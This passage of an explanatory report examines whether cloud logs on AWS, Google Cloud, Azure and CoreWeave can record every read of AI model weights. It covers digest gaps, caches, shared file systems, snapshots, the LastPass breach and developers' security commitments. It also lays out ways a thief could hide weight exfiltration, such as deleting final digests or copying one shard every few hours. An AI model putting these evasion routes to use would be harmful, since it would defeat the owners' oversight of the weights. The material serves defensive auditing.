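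AWS provides a command, validate-logs, to check for gaps, but it can't check the log files listed in an invalid digest file. AWS's sample output reports 22 of 23 digest files and 63 of 63 log files as valid. The 63 apparently leave out any log files from the hour covered by the invalid digest, so the sample gives no assurance about that hour.

### What valid digests leave open

Digests protect the files that CloudTrail delivered, whatever those files contain. In the February example, the trail recorded only writes for two weeks, so the log would have no reads from those weeks even if every digest were valid.

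The chain of digests also breaks when someone turns off validation or stops or deletes the trail. In AWS's example, a customer disables validation at noon on 2 January and turns it back on at noon on 10 January. CloudTrail never makes digests for the log files it delivered in those eight days, so this check cannot detect changes to those files. The first digest after the break has no link to the one before it.

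An intruder could use a break in the chain of digests to hide the end of a log. When someone stops a trail, CloudTrail delivers a final digest that can cover events up to and including StopLogging. If the intruder then deletes that digest, the few before it and the log files they list, no later digest refers to the deleted ones, and logging appears to have stopped several hours earlier than it did. The StopLogging entry in the event history would show the real time, but only for 90 days unless the developer has a separate archive.

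Some failures have harmless causes. AWS warns that a service disruption or a faulty bucket policy can delay or prevent the delivery of digests, and that the chain may look broken while CloudTrail redelivers them. CloudTrail also creates separate "backfill" digests for log files that it processed too late to include in the original digests. If a developer deletes old log files on a schedule to save money, the command reports them as "not found", just as it would if an intruder had deleted them. The reviewer needs the developer's retention policy to distinguish the two cases.

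The command works only on files in the location where CloudTrail delivered them, and it needs read access to that bucket. An outside reviewer who has only a copy of the files can't use it, but can write a validation tool instead. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* gives the steps, which include fetching the public keys for the period, finding the key that matches each digest, verifying the signature, and recalculating the hash of every listed file. The developer should also provide the digests' signatures, because S3 stores them in object metadata, which an ordinary download may omit.

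### Write-once storage and logs without digests

Digests reveal a deletion but can't undo it. To prevent deletions, a developer can keep its logs in write-once storage, which lets a system add files but stops anyone from changing or deleting them for a set period. Microsoft calls this immutable storage and recommends it for protecting archived Azure logs from modification. Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage have comparable features, called Object Lock and Bucket Lock.

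Some of these protections have a weaker form that an administrator with special permission can lift. A reviewer should ask which form the developer uses and when the protection ends. AWS also suggests using MFA Delete for digest files, so that permanently deleting one requires a one-time code from a separate device.

These measures matter more for logs that have no digests. AWS notes that S3's server access logs have neither signatures nor hashes. When S3 delivers them directly to a bucket, they are plain text files, and someone with permission to replace them could remove a line without leaving any sign in the file. That bucket must be in the same account as the bucket that holds the weights, so the same administrators may control both.

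A developer can reduce this risk by sending the server access log through CloudWatch to a different account, or by copying the files regularly to write-once storage there. An intruder would then have to alter each file before the next copy. Azure's log store and its older storage logs need similar backups, because the log store has a purge operation that removes records and customers can delete the contents of the older logs.

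## What a log entry shows about a read

A reviewer with a complete, unaltered log still has to work out who read the weights and how much they read. On all three clouds, an entry for a normal signed-in read includes the account, the object, the time and a network address. The logs differ in what they record about how much data was read, and an account name often doesn't identify a person.

### One download from S3

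AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* has a sample entry from the S3 server access log, for one person or program downloading one file. These are its most useful fields:

| Field | Value in the sample |
|---|---|
| request_time | 29 April 2026, 14:32:16 UTC |
| requester | The role DataAnalystRole, with its account number |
| remote_ip | 203.0.113.45 |
| operation | REST.GET.OBJECT |
| key_name | reports/2026/quarterly-summary.parquet |
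| http_status | 200 (success) |
| bytes_sent_size | 1,048,576 |
| object_size | 1,048,576 |
| total_duration | 45 milliseconds |
| authentication_type | AuthHeader |
| source_region | us-east-1 |

If the number of bytes sent matches the object size, S3 sent the whole file. AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format* gives example values of 2,662,992 bytes sent and an object size of 3,462,992 bytes, which would mean the requester received about 77 per cent of the object.

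The log has no field for the byte range. If a program fetches a 17 GB shard in pieces of 256 MiB, it leaves 64 entries, and the bytes sent add up to the size of the shard. A program that fetched the first piece 64 times would leave almost the same entries, so a reviewer can't tell the two apart from the sizes alone and should assume the program read the whole shard.

If authentication_type is "QueryString", the permission was in the web address, as in a signed link. The requester recorded in the log is then the account that signed the link, which may not belong to the person who used it.

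The source_region field gives the AWS Region that the request came from. It is empty for addresses outside AWS and for some private connections. A developer that serves a model from only one Region should look into any read from another Region, although a thief could avoid this check by renting a machine in the right one.

### How the other logs compare

| | CloudTrail | S3 server access log | Google Cloud Data Access log | Azure StorageRead log |
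|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time recorded | When the request finished | When the request arrived | Time of the operation | When the request arrived |
| Caller | User or role, with access key ID | User or role | Account's email address | ID of the user or application |
| Source address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with port number |
| Object name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bytes sent | Check a real entry | Yes | Not in Google's guide | Yes |
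| Time taken | No | Yes | Not in Google's guide | Yes |
| Result | Error code if the request failed | HTTP status | Status code | HTTP status |

According to AWS, CloudTrail lacks four fields that the server access log has: the object's size, the total time, the time S3 spent processing the request, and the referer (the web page that led to the request). The lack of a size field matters little for weights, because a reviewer can get each shard's size from a file listing. CloudTrail entries can include a byte count in a section called additionalEventData, and the reviewer should check that the developer's entries have one.

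AWS also publishes a sample CloudTrail entry for a GetObject call to S3 Tables, its service for tabular data. The entry contains the user's name, the access key ID, the network address, the program that made the request, and the name of the file. The access key ID helps group reads that used the same credentials.

AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines an event's time as when the request was completed, whereas the server access log records when the request arrived. Suppose an administrator removes an account's access at 15:00, and CloudTrail logs a read by that account at 15:01. The removal may still have worked, because the read could be a slow download of a large shard that started at 14:59.

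A developer that runs both AWS logs can match their entries by request ID. CloudTrail entries are in no specific order, according to AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts*, so the reviewer should sort them by time first.

Azure's entries have two fields that help trace how a caller got access. One is the ID of the role assignment that allowed the read, which a reviewer can look up to see who received that role. The other is a hash of the caller's sign-in token. If two entries have the same hash but very different network addresses, somebody may have stolen the token. Microsoft notes that the status may be "Unknown" if something interrupts the request, so a reviewer who searches only for successful reads could miss a partial download.

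### From an account to a person

The requester in the 2026 sample is DataAnalystRole. If twelve analysts use that role, any of them could have downloaded the file. In a more helpful, older example from AWS, the requester is a role called ADFS-Dev followed by the session name bob@example.com, so the developer can identify Bob by his email address. A session name that the serving program chose would identify a job or a machine at best.

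Google's entries have two fields for this problem, which Google Cloud calls serviceAccountDelegationInfo and serviceAccountKeyName. A service account is an account for software. If an employee signs in as herself and then acts through the service account, the first field can show her identity. If she copies the service account's key to her laptop and uses it there, the second field shows which key she used, but anyone else with a copy would leave the same entry. (Google also removes the identity from some browser downloads.)

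Google Cloud lets callers add their own information to a log entry by sending extra headers with the request. A request can carry up to four of these headers, and each value can be up to 1,200 characters long. Google's examples include a job ID, a user ID, a ticket number and a written justification.

The caller writes these headers, so a thief can leave them out or invent them. They are still useful if the developer compares them with other records. If every server that loads a model has to send its job ID, and the developer keeps a separate list of jobs, then a read with no job ID, or with the ID of a job that never ran, needs an explanation. A thief could copy the ID of a real job, but a job that should have fetched each of 96 shards once would then have about 192 entries.

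Headers on signed links are harder to fake. The link's creator must sign the headers too, so a recipient shouldn't be able to change them without invalidating the link. A developer could put each recipient's name in the link they receive, and the name would then appear in every log entry for that link.

### Mitiga's criticism of Google's log

In March 2023, the cloud security company Mitiga reported that Google used one event name, storage.objects.get, for reading a file, downloading it, copying it to an external server and reading its metadata (The CyberWire, *Mitiga on forensic visibility and the Google Cloud Platform*, 2023). Mitiga argued that a company with thousands or millions of such events couldn't tell whether anyone had stolen its data, or what they had taken.

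Google accepted that it could improve the log for investigations of this kind, but said "we don't consider it a vulnerability". It worked with Mitiga on a list of recommendations, two of which restrict where data can go. One sets up a perimeter around a customer's cloud services, and the other blocks requests from the customer's network to other organisations' resources. For customers who use neither, Google suggested searching for reads at unusual times, from unusual accounts or addresses, or in unusual numbers.

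No storage service can tell whether a program only viewed a file or also saved it, which is part of what Mitiga asks for. A program has to receive a file's contents to view it, and the service can't see what the program does with them afterward. A more serious problem is that reading a file's metadata and reading its contents can be logged under the same event name. Somebody who checks the size of all 96 shards and somebody who steals them could each leave 96 such entries. AWS uses different names for the two operations, HeadObject and GetObject.

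Google Cloud's current guide lists reading a file's metadata and reading its contents as separate operations of the same type, DATA_READ, and doesn't specify whether their event names now differ. A developer can find out by fetching the metadata of one file and the contents of another, then comparing the log entries. If the entries look alike, a reviewer has to treat every such entry as a possible download.

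Copying between buckets is now easier to recognise because the read entry includes the destination bucket's name. This matters most when the destination belongs to an outsider, because Google logs the write in the outsider's project, where the developer can't see it. The bucket name in the read entry may then be the developer's only direct evidence of where the weights went. An ordinary download to a server elsewhere has no destination bucket, so the developer would have only the network address.

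### CloudTrail's five-minute summaries

In November 2025, AWS introduced a feature that condenses data events into five-minute summaries (AWS, 2025). The feature requires a trail that already records data events, and AWS charges by the number of events it analyses. The individual events remain available.

AWS's *Aggregating data events* describes three types of summary, which count activity by operation, by resource or by principal. One sample summary records 1,000 uploads between 19:20 and 19:25 on 17 November 2025, with 800 to one bucket, 150 to a second and 50 to a third. It doesn't include object names, network addresses or the times of individual uploads.

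Those omissions are crucial for weights, because a count of 960 reads could mean ten full loads of a 96-shard model or 960 reads of a single shard. The summary by principal could show that an unfamiliar role had used the bucket, which is a good reason to check the detailed log. But AWS says the summaries show "top users and actions", so a role that made only a few requests might not appear.

A thief who copies the model slowly would be almost invisible in a log that summarizes reads every five minutes. Suppose the model is stored in 96 shards and servers load it 10,000 times in a 30-day month, with one request per shard. Each summary would then count about 111 reads on average. A thief who uses the serving program's role and takes one shard every seven and a half hours would have the whole model by the end of the month, without ever adding more than one read to a summary.

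If a developer keeps the summaries for years but deletes the individual events after a few weeks, it can give a reviewer the number of reads in each period, but not a record of every read. A reviewer who receives log files can recognise summaries by their category, "Aggregated".

### The LastPass theft

In 2022, a thief copied customer data from backups that the password manager company LastPass kept in Amazon S3. The thief had valid credentials, so the reads looked authorised.

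LastPass's chief executive, Toubba (2023), in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*, explained that the thief first stole source code and internal secrets through a software engineer's laptop. The thief used that information to target a senior engineer and planted malware by exploiting a flaw in third-party software. The senior engineer's credentials gave access to the backups. ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), a decision by the UK's data protection regulator, gives most of the dates:

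| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The thief gets into the senior engineer's password vault, which contains the AWS access key |
| 19 August to 22 September | The thief copies the backups, according to AWS logs |
| 15 October | GuardDuty produces its first alert about this theft |
| 2 November | LastPass's security team learns of the alert |
| 27 November | LastPass concludes that the thief may have accessed personal data |
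| 15 December | Further information from AWS confirms the theft |

LastPass said in its incident report, quoted in IT Business' *Senior LastPass developer’s home computer hacked*, that alerting and logging were on at the time but "did not immediately indicate the anomalous behavior". The thief used a senior engineer's valid credentials, and other people were using the same storage, so investigators initially struggled to separate the thief's activity from legitimate work.

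GuardDuty raised the alert more than three weeks after the copying had ended, because the thief tried to use AWS roles for actions the roles didn't allow. If the thief had stopped after downloading the backups, there might never have been an alert. LastPass then lost another 18 days because the alert went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff at its sister company, GoTo, and nobody was sure who should investigate.

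The logs were much more useful after the theft. OIPC's *P2023-ND-014* (2023), a decision by the privacy regulator of Alberta, Canada, quotes LastPass as saying that the thief copied five pieces of a database between 8 and 22 September. LastPass could date each piece, and the latest was from 16 September. The thief was therefore still collecting new backups about a month after the copying began. The ICO's longer period probably also covers other files.

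The ICO refers only to "AWS logs", which could mean CloudTrail data events, server access logs or records that AWS held itself. LastPass needed more information from AWS to confirm the theft, so its own records may have been incomplete. Decryption records probably wouldn't have helped, because LastPass encrypted the backups with a key it supplied to S3, which S3 can use without calling KMS.

An AI developer could find a similar theft even harder to spot. LastPass could have treated large reads as unusual, because companies rarely need to download a whole set of backups, but a busy model's servers read all of its weights many times a day. However, the developer knows which machines should be loading the model. Comparing the network addresses in the read log with a list of those machines every day could catch a thief who uses the serving program's credentials from somewhere else, but not one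 who has broken into the servers themselves.

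## Copies of the weights outside the logged buckets

People and programs can read the weights from a copy, such as one on a server's disk or in a GPU's memory, without sending a request to the bucket that holds the original. A developer could therefore log every read from its bucket and still have no record of most reads of the weights.

### One load for 500 machines

Large AI clusters often use a shared file system, which many machines can read as if it were a local folder. Amazon FSx for Lustre provides one, and customers can link it to an S3 bucket. According to AWS's *Importing changes from your data repository*, FSx copies a file's content from the bucket when a program first opens the file, then serves later reads from that copy. A customer can also preload a whole directory.

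Suppose a developer preloads a model the size of Kimi K3, with 1.56 TB of weights in 96 shards, and 500 machines then each load the whole model from the file system.

| Where the weights are | Number of copies | What the bucket's read log records |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket | 1 | Every request to the bucket |
| Shared file system | 1 | One load, with at least one entry per shard |
| Local disks, if the machines use them | Up to 500 | Nothing more |
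| Main memory | Up to 500, often only briefly | Nothing more |
| GPU memory | 500 | Nothing more |

The machines read 780 TB in total, but the bucket sent only 1.56 TB, or 0.2 per cent of that. If every machine reloads the model once a day for 30 days, the file system serves 15,000 loads, but the bucket's log contains only one. If the machines had loaded the model directly from the bucket, the log would have at least 48,000 entries for the first day.

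An intruder on any of the 500 machines could copy the model from the file system without adding an entry to the bucket's log. The copying wouldn't appear in the decryption records either, because S3 doesn't need to decrypt anything for these reads. An intruder with full control of a machine could also copy the weights from its memory, which doesn't involve any storage service.

The entries for the one logged load probably don't identify a person either. AWS creates a separate role for each FSx for Lustre file system linked to a bucket, with a name that starts with "AWSServiceRoleForFSxS3Access_" and includes the file system's ID. If FSx reads the bucket under this role, as the name suggests, a reviewer can search the read log for that prefix to list the file systems that may hold copies of the weights.

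### What the shared file systems log

FSx has several kinds of monitoring, but AWS doesn't describe any log of individual file reads. AWS's *Monitoring Amazon FSx for Lustre file systems* explains that CloudTrail records calls to the FSx service, such as the creation of a file system. A separate feature called "Lustre logging" records only errors and warnings about moving data to and from the linked bucket. It is on by default for file systems that customers create in the web console and off by default for those they create from the command line.

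FSx also reports totals to CloudWatch every minute, including the bytes that machines read from the file system and the number of active connections. CloudWatch keeps these totals for 15 months. As with Azure's metrics, one stolen copy of a busy model would barely change the byte count. The number of connections could be more useful. If 500 machines normally keep one connection open each, a 501st connection would deserve investigation, though an intruder on one of the existing machines wouldn't need a new connection.

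Google's equivalent, Managed Lustre, copies files from a bucket when a customer requests an import. By default, the service reads the bucket through its own account, so the bucket's log would presumably show that account instead of the engineer who requested the import. The engineer's identity should appear in Managed Lustre's own log, if the developer has turned that log on. Google Cloud's *Audit logging* classes the import as DATA_WRITE and an export as DATA_READ, and lists no operation for a machine reading a file.

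Turning on DATA_READ for Cloud Storage doesn't turn it on for Managed Lustre, which is a separate service in Google's settings. An export from Managed Lustre can send the weights to a bucket in another project, and a developer that had enabled read logging only for Cloud Storage would have no DATA_READ entry for that export. Developers should enable both DATA_READ and DATA_WRITE for Managed Lustre, or for all services.

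Copying the weights can also loosen the access rules. Managed Lustre gives imported files the mode 755 unless the objects carry file permissions from an earlier export, according to Google Cloud's *Transfer data to or from Cloud Storage*. On Linux, this mode lets every user on the machine read the file. Even if the bucket allows only one role to read the weights, every account on every machine that can reach the imported copy can read it, unless the developer restricts access to the folders or changes the mode.

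Some file systems send large reads to the bucket. Amazon S3 Files, for example, makes a bucket look like a folder and keeps some data in its own fast storage. The service doesn't log file reads or writes, according to AWS's *Monitoring and auditing S3 Files*. But according to AWS's *Working with Amazon S3 Files*, reads of 1 MiB or more come directly from the bucket and cost the same as ordinary S3 read requests. The bucket's read log, if it is on, should therefore include most loads of a large model.

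There are two exceptions. S3 Files always serves recently changed data from its own storage until it has copied the changes to the bucket, so a machine could read a newly saved model before the bucket has it. By default, the service imports only files smaller than 128 KiB into its fast storage, but customers can raise that limit. If a developer raised it above the size of the shards, a thief could read them in pieces smaller than 1 MiB without the bucket receiving a request.

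### Caches on a server and in the cloud

Cloud Storage FUSE, Google's software for using a bucket as a folder, can keep temporary copies of files in a cache on a server's disk or in its memory to speed up repeated reads. Google Cloud recommends this cache for serving model weights. While a cached file is current, the software reads it without sending any request to Cloud Storage.

By default, the software treats a cached file as current for 60 seconds. After that, the next read starts with a request for the file's metadata. If the file hasn't changed, the software uses the cached copy. Google's read log could then have an entry for the metadata request even though the bucket sent none of the weights. These entries record only some of the reads from the cache, and a longer period produces fewer of them. Google advises customers to make the period as long as their workload allows, and they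 can make it unlimited.

Any user or process with access to the cache directory can read the files in it. Google also warns that data may remain there after a restart and recommends deleting it. If a developer removes a role's access to the bucket, a readable copy could remain on a server where that role had worked.

The developer has to use a server's own operating system to record reads of files on that server. Linux can log which process opened a chosen file, but an administrator has to set this up on every machine, and an intruder with full control of a machine can turn the logging off.

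Google also offers Rapid Cache (formerly Anywhere Cache), a cache inside its cloud. A customer creates a cache in one zone, a part of a region, and it answers read requests from machines in that zone in place of the bucket. In Google's guide *Scalable AI starts with storage*, Weinmeister (2025) recommends always using it when up to thousands of GPUs load the same weights at once.

Google Cloud's *Rapid Cache* doesn't specify whether reads from the cache appear in the bucket's read log. They may well appear, since programs use the same requests with or without the cache, and Google charges for these reads, so it must count them. A developer can find out by reading a test file several times from a machine in the cache's zone and counting the log entries. If only the first read appears, the log could omit nearly all loads of a popular model.

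A reviewer can at least find out whether a cache existed from Google Cloud's Admin Activity log, which is always on and records the creation, updating and disabling of these caches. Data stays in a cache for 24 hours to seven days after its last read, depending on the customer's setting, so repeated reads can keep the weights there indefinitely.

### Disks and snapshots

Developers can also copy weights to a cloud disk that many machines share. Google Cloud's *Accelerate AI/ML data loading with Hyperdisk ML* describes a disk that up to 2,500 machines can read at the same time. A Google tutorial shows how to load Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, onto such a disk. The user copies the files from a bucket to the disk, makes the disk read-only, and takes a snapshot, which is a saved copy from which the user can make new disks.

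If the bucket's read log is on, it records the copying of the files to the first disk. Making ten more disks from the snapshot and attaching each to 2,500 machines would add no entries to that log, because none of those steps involves the bucket.

CloudTrail's management events show when somebody creates, copies or shares a snapshot of an Amazon EBS disk. In July 2021, AWS added optional data events for requests that read a snapshot's contents directly, block by block (AWS, 2021). AWS treats snapshots and S3 objects as separate resource types, so a trail that logs every object read may not log any snapshot reads.

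These data events cover only direct requests to the snapshot. A person can also make a new disk from the snapshot, attach it to a machine and read the files there. CloudTrail would log the disk's creation and attachment as management events, but it would not log the file reads.

When another account reads a shared snapshot, AWS doesn't send the data events to the snapshot's owner. The owner of an S3 bucket, by contrast, can receive records of another account's reads. If an intruder shares a snapshot of the weights with an outside account, the management event that records the sharing may be the last entry the developer gets. The developer should treat that entry as a possible theft of the whole model, even if it has no record of anyone reading the snapshot.

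### Copies on several clouds

Several leading developers use more than one cloud. In November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, would offer Claude models, which Amazon's and Google's clouds already offered. That month, OpenAI, a long-standing Azure customer, announced a $38 billion agreement to use Amazon's cloud, AWS. It had also signed a contract with CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPUs.

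These announcements are about computing capacity and sales, and the companies didn't disclose where they keep the weights. But a machine needs a model's weights in memory to run it, so a developer that serves the same model from three clouds has at least three sets of copies. Fetching 1.56 TB from another company's data centre every time a server starts would be slow and expensive, so each cloud probably also has its own stored copy.

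Developers need to decide separately whether to log reads of each stored copy. Suppose a developer copies a model from a logged S3 bucket to Azure, and servers in Azure then load the model from that copy. The S3 log records only the one load made for the copying. The later reads appear only in Azure's StorageRead log, if the developer has turned it on for that storage account.

The three largest cloud providers, AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, log configuration changes by default, but other providers may not. In October 2026, CoreWeave still offered audit logging for its object storage only in limited availability, and customers had to ask its support team to enable it. This included the log of administrative events, such as the creation of access keys. A CoreWeave customer who had never asked for logging would therefore have no record of reads or configuration changes.

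CoreWeave's organisation-wide setting for read logging covers only buckets that the customer creates after turning it on. If a developer uploaded its weights to a bucket in August and turned on the setting in October, reads of that bucket would stay unlogged until somebody enabled logging for it separately. The reviewer should therefore ask for each bucket's logging setting.

### Reads by the provider's staff

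A cloud provider's employees may be able to reach a customer's data, for example while fixing a fault. The ordinary read log isn't designed to record this kind of access. Google describes its Data Access entries as records of user-driven operations, and offers a separate log, Access Transparency, for actions its own staff take on customers' content. Access Transparency entries include a reason for the access, such as a support request. The customer must enable the log, and it has exceptions, including when the law forbids Google to tell the customer.

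Microsoft's closest equivalent, Customer Lockbox, lets a customer approve or reject an engineer's request to access the customer's data. It also has exceptions, such as emergencies and legal demands. A developer on any other cloud should ask the provider which staff actions it records and whether customers can see the records.

These logs help when an honest provider has a careless or dishonest employee. They are weaker evidence if the provider itself is dishonest, because it writes the logs and controls the underlying systems. A developer that wants to claim a record of every read should either include reads by the provider's staff, with these logs as support, or explicitly exclude them from the claim.

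### Keeping the weights in fewer places

A developer can make the bucket's log more informative by keeping fewer copies of the weights outside the bucket. RAND recommends centralising all copies in a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and hardening the interfaces through which people and programs use the model. It argues that most uses don't require flexible read access to the full weights. For example, a researcher testing how a model answers questions can send them to a server without having access to the weight files.

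When fewer readers use a bucket, a reviewer can compare its log with the reads that should have happened. Suppose only one loading job may read the bucket, and once a week it copies the model's 96 shards to the shared file system with one request per shard. A year's log should then contain 52 loads of 96 requests, or 4,992 entries. The reviewer could check every entry against the release schedule, and a single extra read would stand out more than it would in the log of a bucket that is read constantly.

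Weinmeister also recommends keeping models in one central bucket, partly so that everyone in an organisation works from "a single, auditable source". The same guide recommends caches and shared disks for speed, which add copies to track.

Centralising storage doesn't remove the copies on the 500 machines, which need the weights to run the model. The developer has to protect those copies with other controls, such as preventing employees from logging in to the machines and restricting what the machines can send out. If those controls work, the log entry for one load into the cluster is useful evidence, because nobody could take the files from there. But if any engineer can open the shared folder, the entry shows only when the weights became available to everyone with access to the cluster.

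## What developers say about logging access to weights

AI developers publish a fair amount about protecting model weights but very little about logging reads of them. Anthropic's published accounts of its weight security contain no claim that it records every read. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its extracts from the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta and G42 contain no such claim either. These developers mostly claim to restrict who can reach the weights. Anthropic also claims to monitor access and to collect its logs in one place.

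### Anthropic's two-party control and egress limits

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which are meant to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes monitoring access to critical assets, including model weights, as "a key task" and names two controls that make it easier. The paper doesn't specify which kinds of access Anthropic records or how long it keeps the records.

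One of these controls, two-party control, requires an employee who needs access to the weights to sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

This rule should leave a useful record of who asked for access and why, but it records permissions rather than reads. Suppose an engineer gets two hours' access to look for a fault in one shard. The approval would include her reason, but only a read log could show whether she fetched that shard or all 96. A reviewer with both records could also search for reads that employees made when no approval was in force. The rule applies to employees, so it presumably doesn't cover the serving program, which makes nearly all the reads.

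The other control limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold weights. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and didn't publish them. Such limits could matter because copying out a 1.56 TB model takes about four hours at 100 MB per second but 18 days at 1 MB per second.

A developer could reasonably argue that such limits are worth more than a read log, because a thief who takes the weights from a server's disk or memory doesn't read from the bucket but still has to get them out. These limits support the claim that nobody removed the weights, but not the claim that the developer recorded every read. They may also miss a copy that stays inside the same cloud provider's network, for example in another customer's bucket.

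### Anthropic's statements in 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weights. The closest to a read log is "Aggregated logging with automated anomaly detection". Aggregation combines existing log entries, so if nobody has turned on data events for a bucket, the aggregated log will contain no reads from it for the anomaly detection to examine.

Three other controls on the list bear on the conditions for a complete record:

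- Anthropic blocks people from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, which limits stray copies.
- It rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, so a thief with stolen credentials would also need a foothold inside.
- It makes privileged cloud identities sign in again every hour.

All three make theft harder, but none of them records a read.

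The report also treats state attackers with novel methods and "sophisticated insiders" as outside the scope of the protections. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These insiders have the easiest route to the weights. Anthropic doesn't claim to have a complete read log, which would be one of the few checks on them.

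ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the next report, lists ten controls again, including centralised monitoring with anomaly detection. This time Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. A reader therefore can't tell whether the monitoring has an exception.

A company can accurately say it monitors an activity while checking only one event in 5,000. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic applies some monitors of its internal AI use to all traffic of a given type and others to 25, 5, 0.2 or 0.02 per cent of it. Those figures are for AI conversations and tool use, not reads of weights, and Anthropic may treat weights more strictly.

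Anthropic's goal comes closer to a complete record. In the October 2026 version of its safety roadmap, the company aims for "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and plans to have AI search them for threats from insiders and attackers (Anthropic, 2026). The target date is 1 January 2027. One stated purpose is to prevent theft of its models, so the records may well include reads of weights, but the public roadmap doesn't mention those reads. The January target also suggests that the company didn't have comprehensive records in October.

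Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a possible pilot in which everyone, including researchers, would use models through an interface rather than handle the raw weights. This would have reduced the number of reads to record, and it resembles RAND's advice on hardened interfaces. By April 2026 the company had chosen two other projects instead.

### Weights held by partners

Anthropic's February inventory includes the commercial models it offers through other companies' clouds and versions for national security customers on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. An outside reviewer without a security clearance presumably couldn't inspect any logs on the classified clouds.

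In its 2025 report, Anthropic required partners to have equivalent security controls, including "audit logging". That phrase doesn't specify whether reads must be logged, so a partner on AWS could meet the requirement with the default log, which doesn't record object reads. Anthropic's contracts may be more specific.

A critic argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the companies whose computers it uses. The post is about theft by spies inside those companies, and Anthropic's deputy security chief left a note in response. The argument also applies to logs. If staff at one of those companies can reach the weights by a route the company doesn't record, the developer can't fill that gap from its own logs.

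### The other developers

METR compared 12 safety policies and found weight security measures in all but one, that of the South Korean company Naver. The developers describe these measures in very different ways.

Meta's policy limits access to a model at its critical risk level to "a small number of experts" and calls for protections against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Magic, a coding company, plans strong access controls and authentication once its models become proficient in the dangerous areas it tracks. G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, sets goals, such as making it highly unlikely that a malicious person or organisation would obtain the weights. A company could meet that goal with or without a read log.

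The practices OpenAI requires for its High capability models fall under headings such as "Access Management", "Operational Security" and "Auditing and Transparency". METR reproduces these headings without the details, so OpenAI's full policy may contain more about logging.

Google DeepMind addresses logging indirectly, by recommending a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, such as level 2 for a model that helps with cyberattacks and level 3 for one that substantially speeds up AI research. RAND's level 2 includes a record of direct access to the weights, so a reviewer could fairly ask Google DeepMind for that record. The company might answer that it adopted RAND's goals but not its list of measures, because it describes the levels as goals and principles and expects the measures to change.

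The table compares the developers' statements with the five conditions for a complete record of reads.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta and G42, in METR's extracts |
|---|---|---|
| The log is a read log | Not stated; the company monitors access to weights | Not stated; Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels |
| It covers every bucket, caller and kind of request | Not stated; two-party control covers employees | Not stated |
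| It ran without gaps | Not stated | Not stated |
| Its entries show who read what | Not stated; access requests include a reason | Not stated |
| Nobody could read a copy elsewhere | Not stated; the company blocks writing weights to storage outside its perimeter | Not stated |

A developer marked "Not stated" may still meet the condition. Any of these companies could have excellent read logs and have chosen not to describe them, but an outsider can't cite their statements as evidence of such logs.

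### What security guidance asks for

RAND's levels are the most specific guidance on this subject, but they refer to access to weights in general rather than requests to a storage service, so auditors could disagree about what counts as access. Some might count every load by a serving program, while others might count only access by people and so pass a log that omits thousands of loads a month.

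METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice into a sample policy for an imaginary developer. Developers can sign the Code to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI law. The August 2025 version of the sample policy includes encrypting unreleased weights, "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights" and measures against insider threats.

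A developer could satisfy the phrase about limiting unmonitored internal access while still leaving some reads unmonitored, for example by cutting the unmonitored share from half to a tenth. The word "internal" may also exclude reads by a partner or through a signed link. METR warns that the draft may not fully match the Code and doesn't represent METR's recommendations, so an auditor who has to apply the Code should work from its original text.

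The draft also exempts developers from these security measures for a model that is inferior to one whose weights are publicly available. This makes sense because a thief could download the better model instead. But as open models improve, a developer's older closed models become exempt, and a developer that did only the minimum required could stop logging reads of their weights.

| Wording | Does it name reads of stored objects? | What an auditor could conclude if a developer complies |
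|---|---|---|
| RAND's first level: a log of which account accessed the weights, and when | No, it refers to access | An access log exists, but may not show which shards each account read |
| RAND's second level: a record of all sensitive interactions, including direct access to weights | No, it refers to access | The log should cover all direct access, once the auditor has settled whether that includes programs |
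| METR's draft: limits on unmonitored internal access | No, it refers to unmonitored access | The developer monitors some internal access, and perhaps not all |
| Anthropic's rule for partners: audit logging | No | The partner has an audit log, possibly only of configuration changes |

An audit certificate wouldn't settle a claim about every read either, because auditors commonly test samples. In the version of Anthropic's safety policy that METR quotes, the company expected its audits to test a sample of its security controls in operation. Anthropic has since replaced that version and described its lists of required controls as "overly rigid".

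An auditor can test whether the read log is missing entries by picking 60 loads from the servers' own records and searching for them in the log. If all 60 are there, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that the log misses fewer than one in 20 such loads (0.95^60 is about 0.046). Picking entries from the log and matching them to real loads can't reveal missing entries, because it checks only reads that were logged. Finding all 60 loads is useful evidence that the log works for normal loading, but a thief might use a role or access path that the serving program never uses. The auditor needs the settings to check whether the log covers those.

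### Reasons for withholding the details

Developers have a good reason not to publish their log settings. In the Google Cloud example earlier, the policy exempted the model-loader account from the read log. Anyone who saw that policy would know which account's credentials to steal. Anthropic says it redacted parts of its roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid giving "too much information about our current protections to threat actors".

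Anthropic similarly said in an April 2026 risk report that publishing the full text would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The company planned to show the redacted passages to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

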